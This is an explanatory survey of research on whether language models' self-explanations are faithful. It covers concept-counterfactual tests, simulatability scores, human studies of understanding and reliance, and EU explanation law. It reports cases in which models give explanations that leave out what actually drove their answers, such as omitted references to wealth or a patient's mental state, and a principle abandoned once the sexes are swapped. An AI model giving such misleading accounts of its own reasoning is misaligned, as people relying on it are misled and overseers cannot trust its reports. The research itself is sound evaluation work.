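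Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint tests confuse incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones. They report that other measures count many of the supposedly unfaithful chains as faithful, including more than half of them in some models. This is a fair defence of reasoning that contributed to the answer along with the hint, but it is less helpful to someone who asks why the model refused her rather than approved her. If the model would have approved her without the officer's remark, an explanation that omits the remark leaves out what she wanted to know.

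### Comparing what mattered with what the model mentions

Planted hints reveal only the influences that researchers thought to plant. Matton, Ness and colleagues, in *Walk the Talk?*, apply concept counterfactuals to the information already in a question. The model under test answers the original and every changed version many times. The causal effect of a concept C is then

CE(C) = average of D(answers to the changed question ‖ answers to the original)

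where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The explanation-implied effect, EE(C), is the share of the model's explanations that cite C as an influence. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two across all the concepts in the question. It is 1 if the model mentions concepts exactly in proportion to their effects, and negative if it tends to mention the ones that matter least.

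In one example, GPT-3.5 chose between two applicants for a nursing job, a man of 54 and a woman of 26. It preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials. After the researchers swapped only the sexes, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70%. The causal effect of sex is therefore

0.70 × ln(0.70 / 0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30 / 0.74) ≈ 0.42

None of the explanations mentioned sex, so the explanation-implied effect of sex is 0. They usually cited the candidates' traits and ages. After the swap, one explanation presented the older candidate's age as an advantage.

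Matton and colleagues tested three models on 30 questions designed to bring out social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams:

| Model | Faithfulness, bias questions | Faithfulness, medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

With so few questions, the uncertainty is too large to rank the models. For GPT-4o on the bias questions, the 90% interval runs from 0.24 to 0.86. The individual cases are more informative. One question described a rich man checking an oven and a low-income man asking for help with measurements, and asked which was incompetent. GPT-4o almost always declined to choose, saying that the situation was ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the references to the men's wealth, it often chose the man who asked for help. Those references had apparently made the model cautious, but its explanations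 never mentioned this effect.

In one medical question, a 19-year-old had collapsed at cheerleading practice and was refusing food. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers (0.32), but Claude never cited it in its explanations. It almost always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07. A doctor who relied on these explanations would check her vital signs instead of her mental state.

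### Predicting the next answer

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that tests based on hints and reasoning errors are becoming less useful, because newer models increasingly resist the hints and make fewer errors. They therefore test simulatability instead. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. Another language model sees the question and answer and predicts how the first model will answer a similar question about someone else, both with and without the explanation.

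Hong and Roth call this *counterfactual* simulation. In *forward* simulation, the observer predicts the answer being explained, so an explanation can score well just by revealing that answer.

The score is the *normalized simulatability gain*,

NSG = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

It is the fraction of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver. A score of 1 means that the explanations allow perfect prediction, 0 means that they don't help, and a negative score means that they mislead. For GPT-5.2, the predictors were right 72.50% of the time without explanations and 82.05% with them, so

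NSG = (0.8205 − 0.7250) / (1 − 0.7250) = 0.0955 / 0.2750 ≈ 0.35

The explanations made up about a third of the distance to perfect prediction.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Six contained records of people, and the tasks were to predict heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, income, whether an employee would leave, and whether a bank customer would open a term deposit. The seventh consisted of dilemmas about self-driving cars. In the first six, the two records in a pair differed in at most two features. Five language models served as predictors, and the accuracies are averages over all five. Some of the results were:

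| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All five predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

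Every model's explanations improved predictions on average, with gains from 11% to 37%. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored highest, so greater capability doesn't guarantee more informative explanations. Gains also varied by subject, averaging 42.8% on diabetes and 6.0% on the driving dilemmas, where some models' explanations made predictions worse.

Randomness in the models' answers limits how well they can be predicted, but it doesn't account for most of the shortfall. A predictor that always knew the most likely answer would have reached 78% for Qwen 3 32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B.

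The last column gives the share of explanations that Mayne and colleagues call highly misleading, about 5–15%. They count an explanation as highly misleading if all five predictors guess wrong after reading it. The predictors may have guessed wrong in some of these cases even without the explanation, so the share that misled them could be smaller.

### A principle that lasted for one question

The most striking failure was on a driving dilemma. A car with no brakes could continue into a barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue. It explained that both options would kill four people, and that keeping to the current path is generally better than deliberately steering into pedestrians. The researchers then swapped the men and the women. A reader of the explanation would expect GPT-5.2 to continue again, but it chose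 to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same, after appealing to a principle against actively causing harm.

The men died in both versions. The model gave only one answer to each, so chance could have affected the result, but two models made the same switch, which is hard to reconcile with a principle of inaction.

Another explanation failed in a case more like the loan example. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married and worked as an executive earned more than $50,000 in 1994. Its explanation relied mainly on her occupation and never mentioned race or marital status. It predicted that a Black, divorced woman who was otherwise identical earned less, even though the explanation's main reasons applied equally to her. Race and marital status both changed, so we can't tell from this pair which of them mattered. Changing one concept at a time, as Matton and colleagues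 do, could settle that.

Such cases don't seem to be typical. Across the income questions, changing education or occupation made a highly misleading explanation more likely, but changing race, sex or age did not. Mayne and colleagues think this suggests that models mostly have trouble describing how they use complicated facts, rather than mainly hiding prejudice.

### Does helping mean being true?

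Mayne and colleagues treat predictive value as a measure of faithfulness. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) likewise describes simulatability as a special case of faithfulness. The loan model shows what can go wrong with this. Recall the 200 past applicants, of whom it refused 80 of the 100 who had been out of work and 10 of the 100 others. An observer who always guesses "approve" is right 55% of the time. Now give the observer the false explanation "We refuse people who have been out of work." The observer is right about 80 people in the first group and 90 in the second, which is 85%, and the gain is

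NSG = (0.85 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55) ≈ 0.67

The false explanation scores far higher than any of the 18 models, because being out of work usually occurs with the word that matters. When "was laid off" replaces "lost my job" in those 80 statements, the observer gets them all wrong.

The choice of counterfactuals can therefore determine the result. Mayne and colleagues use real records because edited ones can describe implausible people, such as an executive on an entry-level salary. This concern is reasonable, but real records also preserve the correlations that allow a false explanation to pass. Their limit of two changed features helps, provided the data include people who don't fit those correlations. Distance also matters. For Qwen 3 32B, the gain fell as they allowed the questions to differ more.

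An explanation might also help by describing the problem rather than the model. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) gave several models the same chain of thought for medical calculations, after removing any explicit statement of the answer. Agreement among the models rose from 25% to as much as 66%, and they sometimes agreed on a wrong answer. A chain of thought can evidently steer other models towards a conclusion whether or not it describes how the model that wrote it reached that conclusion.

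To check for this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The original explanations did better, even when the outside model was stronger:

| Explained model | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from other models' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
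| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

This consistent difference is good evidence that models have some knowledge of their own criteria. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation was mainly her short time at the company, and Sonnet 4.5's was her low pay in an entry-level job. When the researchers gave her a longer tenure and a higher degree, GPT-5.2 changed its prediction and Sonnet 4.5 didn't. All five predictors correctly predicted both results when given each model's own explanation, and got both wrong when given the other model's.

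But about nine-tenths of the gain remains when a different model writes the explanation. Part of that may be because models that give the same answer often have similar reasons, so an explanation from one can happen to be faithful to another. Another part comes from correcting the predictors' tendency to predict that the answer would change when it didn't. One predictor, gpt-oss-20b, made this mistake 35% of the time without explanations and 18% with them. An explanation could reduce such mistakes just by making the first answer sound firm.

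The predictors are another source of doubt. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of small text classifiers. On several datasets, the predictors were right more than 70% of the time without seeing any explanations or examples of the classifier's behavior, apparently because they solved the task themselves. Adding explanations changed little. For one set of occupations, a method that described "dentist" with words like "Professor" and "Faculty" scored the same as one that used "Dentistry" and "teeth". When the researchers hid the class names, explanations that revealed them scored best.

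Mayne and colleagues measure gains by subtracting the accuracy without explanations, so predictors that solve the task themselves would tend to make the gains too small. The choice of baseline still affects the ranking. Among the Qwen models, the smallest had the lowest gain in the main test but the highest when the baseline predictor no longer saw the model's first answer. This happened because the smallest model gives the same answer to almost everything, and anyone who learns that can predict it well.

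A low score is also ambiguous. GPT-5.2 once explained that it had chosen arbitrarily between two equally deadly options. If that was true, the explanation was faithful but useless for predicting the next choice.

### Later models and possible remedies

The models in that study date from January 2026 or earlier. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) ran several of these tests on newer but fairly small models in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*. When a planted hint changed the answer, Qwen3.5-9B mentioned it 22.5% of the time and Gemma 4 12B 12.0%, so the old problem persists. On such questions, the normalized gain was negative, at −0.083 for Qwen (though zero is within the margin of error) and −0.190 for Gemma.

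On questions about social bias, the two main measures disagreed:

| Model | Correlation of effects and mentions | NSG |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.780 | 0.006 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.733 | 0.054 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.622 | 0.102 |

The model with the best correlation had the lowest gain, and the one with the worst correlation had the highest gain. The margins of error overlap, so this reversal may be due to chance, but a lender couldn't pick the most faithful of these models by running just one test.

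Training can raise the scores a lot. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes a method that trains a model's explanations and behavior to agree. In an experiment on safety, training the explanations raised the normalized gain from −0.09 to 0.81. Such explanations help anyone who needs to know what the model will do. But the false explanation of the loan model also predicted well, so a high score doesn't show that the model acts for the reasons it gives.

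Luo, Nahian and colleagues change the input rather than the model. A second language model removes the concepts that the explanation didn't mention from the input, and the first model then answers again without seeing its earlier response. If the loan model's explanation mentioned only the applicant's job loss, the second model would remove the officer's remark before the loan model answered again. On the hint questions, this raised the correlation from 0.274 to 0.873 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.335 to 0.924 for Gemma 4 12B.

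The method can't correct an explanation that cites something irrelevant, and it works poorly when a model mentions different concepts each time. Qwen3.5-9B did this on the bias questions, and new unmentioned influences replaced the old ones. The method could also hurt the applicant. If the first explanation left out that she had started a new job in June, the second decision would ignore the best thing in her statement.

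## Testing whether an end user has understood

An explanation can be true of the model and still mislead its reader. Suppose the lender writes to the applicant, "Our model refused you because your statement contains the word 'lost'." This is correct, but she could easily take it to mean that the lender refused her because she lost her job. She would then wrongly expect the model to refuse a man who wrote that he was laid off and to approve a woman who wrote that she lost an umbrella.

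Finding out what readers take from an explanation requires experiments on people. Researchers ask participants whether an explanation is clear, quiz them on its content, have them predict what the model will do in other cases, or check whether it improves their decisions. Asking whether the explanation is clear is the easiest test to run and shows the least about understanding. Someone can pass any of these tests without knowing why the model made its prediction.

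### Saying that it is clear

Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, compared written explanations with highlighted words for spotting fake product reviews. They first interviewed ten people about how they judge reviews. Short, plainly worded reviews seemed genuine to them, while long and detailed ones reminded them of product descriptions. The researchers then had ChatGPT 5.0 classify reviews and give reasons in terms of such cues. In a second prompt, they asked for a "convincing, trustworthy explanation" in simple language. According to one of the resulting explanations, a review was probably fake because its writer had bought the product both as a Christmas present for a daughter and as a birthday present for a son. The highlighted version showed the review itself with the important words shaded.

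For each of six reviews, 166 online shoppers saw the highlighting and the text side by side and compared them on a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (text much better). On average, they rated the text better on all six qualities in the questionnaire. The average rating was 1.33 for satisfaction and 1.31 for ease of understanding, and the lowest was 0.83, for mental effort. One participant said of the highlights, "I cannot understand what it means".

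A lender choosing between the two formats should take this clear preference seriously, but it is weak evidence of understanding. The text and the highlights came from different models, so participants were comparing explanations of two different systems. Naveed and colleagues also designed the text to follow the way people judge reviews, and they say it does not aim to reproduce the classifier's logic. Participants may have found it easy to understand because it matched what they already thought. Their ratings of satisfaction and understanding had a correlation of about 0.99, so they seem to have given one overall judgment on several scales. The researchers advise caution about differences between the scales and acknowledge that they did not test faithfulness. The lender's false letter would score well on such a questionnaire because it is short and gives the reason most people would expect.

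Another experiment suggests that such ratings depend little on where an explanation comes from. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed people a language model's answers to science and mathematics problems, and asked whether the accompanying text had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83% of the explanations that a second model wrote afterwards from the question and answer alone, but for only 56.5% of the reasoning that the first model wrote before answering. The first model's reasoning may not be faithful either, but the second model had no access to it.

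Adding text to a chart also raises ratings. Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo (2025), in *ContextualSHAP*, started with SHAP charts for a model that predicts liver disease from blood tests. Five laypeople and two doctors rated the charts alone, the charts with a simple explanation by ChatGPT, and the charts with an explanation for which ChatGPT had also received background, such as what each test measures. These were their average ratings out of 5 for how well they thought they understood:

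| | Chart only | Chart and simple text | Chart and text with background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 1.55 | 2.64 | 3.28 |
| Doctors | 3.25 | 3.9 | 4.2 |

With the fullest explanation, the laypeople rated their understanding about as highly as the doctors rated theirs with only a chart. The doctors gained less from the text and wanted it to be concise. A study of seven people can't establish much, and Dwiyanti and colleagues call their findings preliminary. The laypeople gave their highest final score (3.8) to the statement that they felt confident they had understood the model's reasoning, but nobody checked whether they had.

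A patient may find an explanation clear and still misunderstand the prediction. For one patient, ChatGPT's text attributed a high enzyme level to liver or bile duct problems, "possibly due to alcohol use", but the prediction model had no information about anyone's drinking. A patient could follow every word of this and wrongly conclude that alcohol use had made her predicted outcome worse.

### Answering questions about it

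A quiz can reveal misunderstanding because users can answer incorrectly. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a web application that shows the inner workings of a language model in several displays and has a second AI model describe each one in ordinary language. One display is an attribution heatmap, a grid that shows how strongly each input token affected each output token. Another is a three-dimensional plot that places the user's prompt among different types of task, and a third is a graph that traces features from layer to layer.

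Eighteen computer science undergraduates tried it for about an hour. They gave the heatmap's ease of use a median rating of 3 out of 5, the lowest in the study, and the clarity of the three-dimensional plot a 5. Heatmaps are therefore likely to be a poor choice for loan applicants, most of whom will have less technical training than these students.

The students also answered three multiple-choice questions about each part of the application. Those with little experience of language models got 95% right on average, those with some experience 98%, and the most experienced 100%. Eidt and Feldhus conclude that the AI descriptions helped close the gap between novices and experts. But they report no group that answered without the descriptions, so the questions may have been easy. A quiz can't reveal a gap when nearly everyone gets full marks. With only 18 people, the study could also have detected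 only a strong link between experience and score. The students also often relied on the facilitator for context.

Computing students are not end users. They have a rough idea of what a model is, and nothing in their lives depended on the predictions they studied. The applicant has a single letter and nobody to ask about it. She also has a strong interest in reading it a certain way, for example as proof that the lender treated her unfairly.

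A reader can also pass a quiz by repeating the explanation without understanding it. In one ELIA example, about the capital of France, the AI description identified a full stop in the prompt as especially influential. A student could correctly name the full stop without knowing why it would matter. Likewise, the applicant could answer that "lost" counted most and still expect the model to approve someone who had lost an umbrella.

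A quiz on the content of an explanation also doesn't test whether that content is true. A reader of the lender's false letter could answer every question about it correctly. ELIA includes an automated checker that compares its descriptions with the data behind each display. The checker failed to confirm 23 of the 204 claims in the heatmap descriptions, so a student could learn those descriptions perfectly and still have learned some mistakes.

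### Misreading highlighted words

People sometimes misread even a display as simple as shading the important words of a text. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed crowdworkers texts with importance scores displayed on the words, and asked how important the words were to the model. The display gave the answer, so nothing else should have affected the ratings, but they also varied with the length of the word and the sentence, the scores of other words in the sentence, and how many examples the participant had already seen. The researchers found similar, though not identical, distortions across several tasks, languages and display styles.

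*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reproduced several of these effects with Wikipedia texts instead of restaurant reviews. How important people thought a word was depended on its length, capitalization and grammatical role, and on how far they had got through the 150 sentences. The effects appeared with both real SHAP scores and random ones. Random scores are unrelated to a word's length, so if people consistently rate long words differently from short ones, the difference must come from the people. Neighboring words also affected the ratings.

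Equal shading on "lost" and "started" might therefore not look equal to the loan applicant. A bigger worry is that, if she reads neighboring words together, she may think the lender shaded "lost my job" when it shaded only "lost", and get the same false idea that the false letter would have given her.

Schuff and colleagues found two ways to correct for word length and repeated exposure. They also recommend testing a display on its intended audience and task before trusting it. This is sensible because the distortions varied between settings.

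Someone who reads the shading correctly learns only that "lost" has a high score. She may not know whether a high score counted for or against her, or whether removing the word would have changed the decision.

### Predicting what the model will do

A harder test is to have people apply what they learned to a new case. In 2020, Hase and Bansal compared people's predictions of a model's behavior before and after they saw explanations, to find out which explanations helped. Later researchers have adopted this design. Hong and Roth use it in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* to test GPT-4's explanations of its own answers.

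Participants saw a yes-or-no question about general knowledge, together with GPT-4's answer, and guessed how GPT-4 would answer a related question. For example, the original might ask whether all birds fly, and the new one whether some birds do. The instructions were to guess the model's answer even if it seemed wrong. Participants then guessed again, this time with GPT-4's explanation. The study used 50 original questions, each with seven kinds of follow-up.

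The 28 participants became much more confident that they could work out GPT-4's answers. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Their accuracy hardly changed:

| Follow-up question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Adds background facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaces a key term with a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Changes a word such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
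| Reverses an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Written freely by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written freely by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Written freely by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| All | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Each kind of follow-up covers 100 predictions, so the overall gain amounts to about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. If we treat the predictions with and without explanations as separate samples, the standard error of the difference is

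√(0.614 × 0.386 / 700 + 0.634 × 0.366 / 700) ≈ 0.026

The gain of 0.020 is smaller than one standard error. The true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of 3 percentage points to a gain of 7.

This calculation is a little unfair, because participants judged the same questions both times, and a paired comparison is more sensitive. The paired result depends on how many predictions changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. With a net gain of 14, it would pass the usual 5% test only if no more than about 50 of the 700 predictions changed. Even that limit would be generous, since predictions by the same person, or about the same original question, are not independent. Hong and Roth acknowledge that their sample has limited power to detect small effects.

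The study gives little evidence that the explanations helped people predict the model's behavior, and much stronger evidence that they made people more confident. No participant saw a question twice without an explanation, so some of the added confidence may have come from the repetition. The participants were students, some of them doctoral students, and most used language models frequently, so a typical loan applicant would probably not do much better.

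Judging from participants' notes, an explanation helped when it contained a rule that applied directly to the follow-up question. It could hurt when it contained a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer. One participant read a comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs, and took it to mean that the model would answer that police officers' work is dangerous.

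The same kind of explanation helps language models far more than it helps people. When Hong and Roth had two models make the predictions instead of people, accuracy rose by an average of about 31 percentage points for the weaker model (GPT-3.5) and 15 for the stronger one (GPT-4.1). Part of the difference comes from the scoring. People had to guess, but the models could decline to answer, which counted as wrong. An explanation could therefore raise a model's score just by making it guess more often.

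When follow-ups added background facts to questions GPT-4 had explained step by step, the explanations led the weaker model to guess more often but not more accurately. It guessed on 67% of the follow-ups without explanations and 95% with them, and those guesses were right 89% and 86% of the time. Counting refusals as wrong, its accuracy rose from 60% to 82%. If we replace each refusal with a coin flip, its accuracy rises only from 77% to 84%, close to the human figures of 76% and 82%.

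The same correction doesn't close the gap everywhere. On follow-ups that reverse an assumption, the model's corrected score is 64% without explanations and 76% with them, while people did worse than chance in both cases. On the questions that people answered, a model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guesses. A language model is therefore a poor substitute for a human reader, which is a reason for caution about the gains that Mayne and colleagues measured using only model predictors.

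Accurate predictions don't prove understanding either. Some participants predicted accurately by assuming that GPT-4 would answer similar questions the same way, which requires no explanation. The false explanation that the loan model refuses people who have been out of work also led to accurate predictions.

### Making better decisions

People often need an explanation to decide whether to follow the model. A helpful explanation should lead them to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones, whereas a merely persuasive one will make them accept more of both.

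Palod and colleagues tested this on high-school graduates, using problems from an entrance exam for India's engineering institutes that few of them could solve. Each participant judged eight of the model's answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. With 25 people in each group, the results were:

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
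|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The researchers' figures support a milder claim than their conclusion that reasoning and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by only about 4 percentage points, and the full reasoning did not raise it at all. The group given no explanation had the highest share of wrong answers among those it accepted (47.3%).

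Arguments for and against exposed errors best, but each percentage is based on only about 100 judgments. The 7-point fall in acceptance of wrong answers is about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The rises of about 14 points in acceptance of right answers are more convincing, at roughly two standard errors.

A second model, which was given only the question and the first model's answer, wrote the arguments on both sides. In one example the answer was correct, and the case against it was mostly a list of mistakes that someone solving the problem might make. Such a list could help a person judge the answer, but it contains no information about how the first model reached it. People could therefore make better decisions with these arguments without understanding anything about the first model.

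Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that the value of an explanation depends heavily on the task. They first had 27 people solve visual puzzles with one piece of a pattern missing. Participants answered on their own, again after seeing the AI's answer, and once more after seeing a text or heatmap explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence rose only after the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5, so the explanations made people more confident without making them more accurate.

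A second experiment, with 100 people, also found no significant benefit from adding a written explanation, a heatmap or probabilities to the AI's answer. People who saw the written explanations corrected only 16.2% of the AI's errors, the lowest share of any group, but the differences between groups narrowly missed statistical significance.

The results were very different for logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The AI was right on six questions out of ten, so anyone who always followed it would score 60%. Each group had 20 people:

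| What people saw | Accuracy | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer and ChatGPT-5's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

The group with ChatGPT-5's explanations was significantly more accurate than each of the others, and it was the only one to outperform the AI. People who saw only the AI's answer did worse than they would have by always accepting it. A likely reason the explanations helped so much is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to check an argument about it, while a sentence about a visual pattern is hard to compare with the picture. Even with the best explanations, people left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

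Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave people something else to check. Their 208 crowdworkers read an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, and chose each time between using the verdict and doing more research. Everyone could open the two documents on which the AI had based its verdict. Some participants also got a written explanation, either of the verdict or of how certain the AI was:

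| Written explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Helpfulness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 3.32 |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 3.88 |
| Of the AI's certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 3.80 |

People rated the written explanations as more helpful, but the differences in their decisions were not statistically significant. In every group, they used correct verdicts about twice as often as incorrect ones. Among people without a written explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55–57% of those who had one, so the explanations seem to have replaced some of the reading. People who trusted the AI more tended to use the explanations more and the documents less, though both links were weak.

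Palod and colleagues mention a 2025 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues in which explanations increased people's reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced their reliance on wrong ones. Warren and colleagues suggest that access to the evidence helps people judge AI output more critically. If they are right, the loan officer should see the applicant's full statement next to any explanation of the refusal.

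The officer could still make a good decision after being given a wrong explanation. If someone says the model refused the applicant because she was out of work, the officer could read that she started a new job in June and overrule the refusal. The officer would still not know that the model reacts to the word "lost".

### Which vocabulary suits which reader

When asked what they like, laypeople clearly favor sentences over shaded words and bare charts. The doctors also liked sentences, as long as there were few of them. The computing students preferred interactive plots to the heatmap, even though both came with written descriptions, so adding sentences may not fix a display that people find confusing.

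The evidence from decisions is more mixed. Explanations in sentences helped people a great deal with logic questions but not at all with visual puzzles. When judging factual claims, people said they relied on the documents more than on anything else. The content of the sentences also matters. In Warren and colleagues' study, the explanations of the AI's certainty quoted fragments of the claim and the evidence that matched or conflicted. For a claim about windmills, one supposed match was between "expended to" and "invested in building". Some participants found these explanations contradictory or hard to follow.

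Asking people to predict a model's output comes closest to measuring whether they understand the model, but this test gives the weakest evidence for any vocabulary of explanation. The gain from GPT-4's explanations was too small to distinguish from chance. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' experiment on scene recognition, named concepts had only a slight advantage over example photographs.

None of these experiments compared the two letters that the lender might send, the accurate one citing the word "lost" and the false one citing a month out of work. The lender could do this fairly cheaply by showing each letter to a group of people with no technical training and asking them what the model would do with "I was laid off in May but started a new job in June" and "I lost my umbrella in May". Readers of the false letter would probably rate it as clearer but get both predictions wrong. Readers of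 the accurate letter should get both right. If many don't, the lender should add a sentence saying that the model would also refuse someone who had lost an umbrella, and run the test again.

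## What the law requires a person to be told

In the European Union, an applicant whom a lender refuses through an automated decision can demand an explanation of how that decision was made. In the United States, a refused applicant is entitled to the main reasons for the refusal, but these may be only a few words long.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, began when a mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. An automated check by the credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet had found that she could not be relied on to pay. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the firm to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The firm sued, saying its trade secrets excused it from telling her any more.

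The firm had already told CK her score and that it had given certain socio-demographic facts about her "equal weighting". An Austrian court found in 2019 that this didn't explain how the firm had arrived at the score. The information also appeared to be false, because the score showed very good credit standing but the phone company had refused her for bad credit. When CK tried to have the 2019 ruling enforced, a court in Vienna asked the Court of Justice what exactly the firm had to tell her.

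Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. When such a decision is necessary for a contract, for example, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give her own view and contest the result. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice held that this gives her a right to an explanation, because nobody can properly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The explanation must concisely and intelligibly cover the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data.

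### Why the formula is not enough

An expert appointed by the court in Vienna thought CK should get her own data, the mathematical formula, the value the firm had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that would have received the same value. The expert also wanted the firm to provide a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

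The Court of Justice held that merely handing over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not satisfy the law, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. Erasmus and colleagues would count a full list of a network's weights as an explanation, but a lender that sent one to an applicant would not have met its duty. A lender with a trillion-weight network owes the applicant the same kind of answer as a lender with the toy model, so if it can't produce one, it has a good reason not to let that network decide alone.

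The Court said that the judges in Vienna "could", for example, find it sufficient for a company to state how far different personal data would have changed the result. Such a statement is a counterfactual, which Páez would not call an explanation. The Court raised this possibility only for one kind of case, and didn't say which changes a company should report.

Choosing how to change an input is harder for a written statement than for a form. If a form includes an address, there is little doubt about what changing it means. But a loan applicant who submitted a written statement might ask what would have happened if she had never lost her job. The model would approve "I have had the same job all year" and refuse "I have never lost my job", although both describe the same history. Because the same fact can lead to either decision, the lender would have to tell her about the wording.

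### Trade secrets

A company can't withhold information from a person just by calling its method a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the company must give the supposedly secret information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's personal data, such as the scores on the expert's list. Austrian law had a general rule denying access when it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court held that EU law rules this out because the authority or court must weigh the interests in each case.

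Under the GDPR, the loan applicant might receive this letter, assuming that the model made the decision alone:

> A computer program refused your loan application. It used only the written statement you sent us, which it checked for two words. "Lost" counts against an application, and "new" counts in its favor, but by less. Your statement contained both. The program would have approved your application without the word "lost", but removing "new" would not have changed the decision. You may contest this decision, tell us your view of it, and ask for a member of staff to review it.

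The letter contains no weights or probabilities, but it tells her which of her data the program used, as the Court specifically required, and gives her something to contest.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

If a loan officer had seen the model's 0.62 and then made the decision, the letter would need a different legal basis, because Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions based *solely* on automated processing. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, also covers decisions that an organization takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems, so a person may be involved (European Commission, *Article 86*).

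Anyone can use this right if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the organization that used the system, here the lender, for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. Leaseurope, a leasing industry federation, notes that the high-risk category includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness.

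To explain the officer's decision, the lender would have to change the opening of the letter to something like "A computer program recommended refusing your application because your statement contains the word 'lost', and a loan officer accepted the recommendation." If the officer had also worried about her debts, the lender would have to say so, since that worry would be a main element of the decision even though the model had no information about them.

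Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. A few days before that date, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force and postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems. According to its text on EUR-Lex, it postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which now apply to systems like the lender's from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amendment changed neither its wording nor its date.

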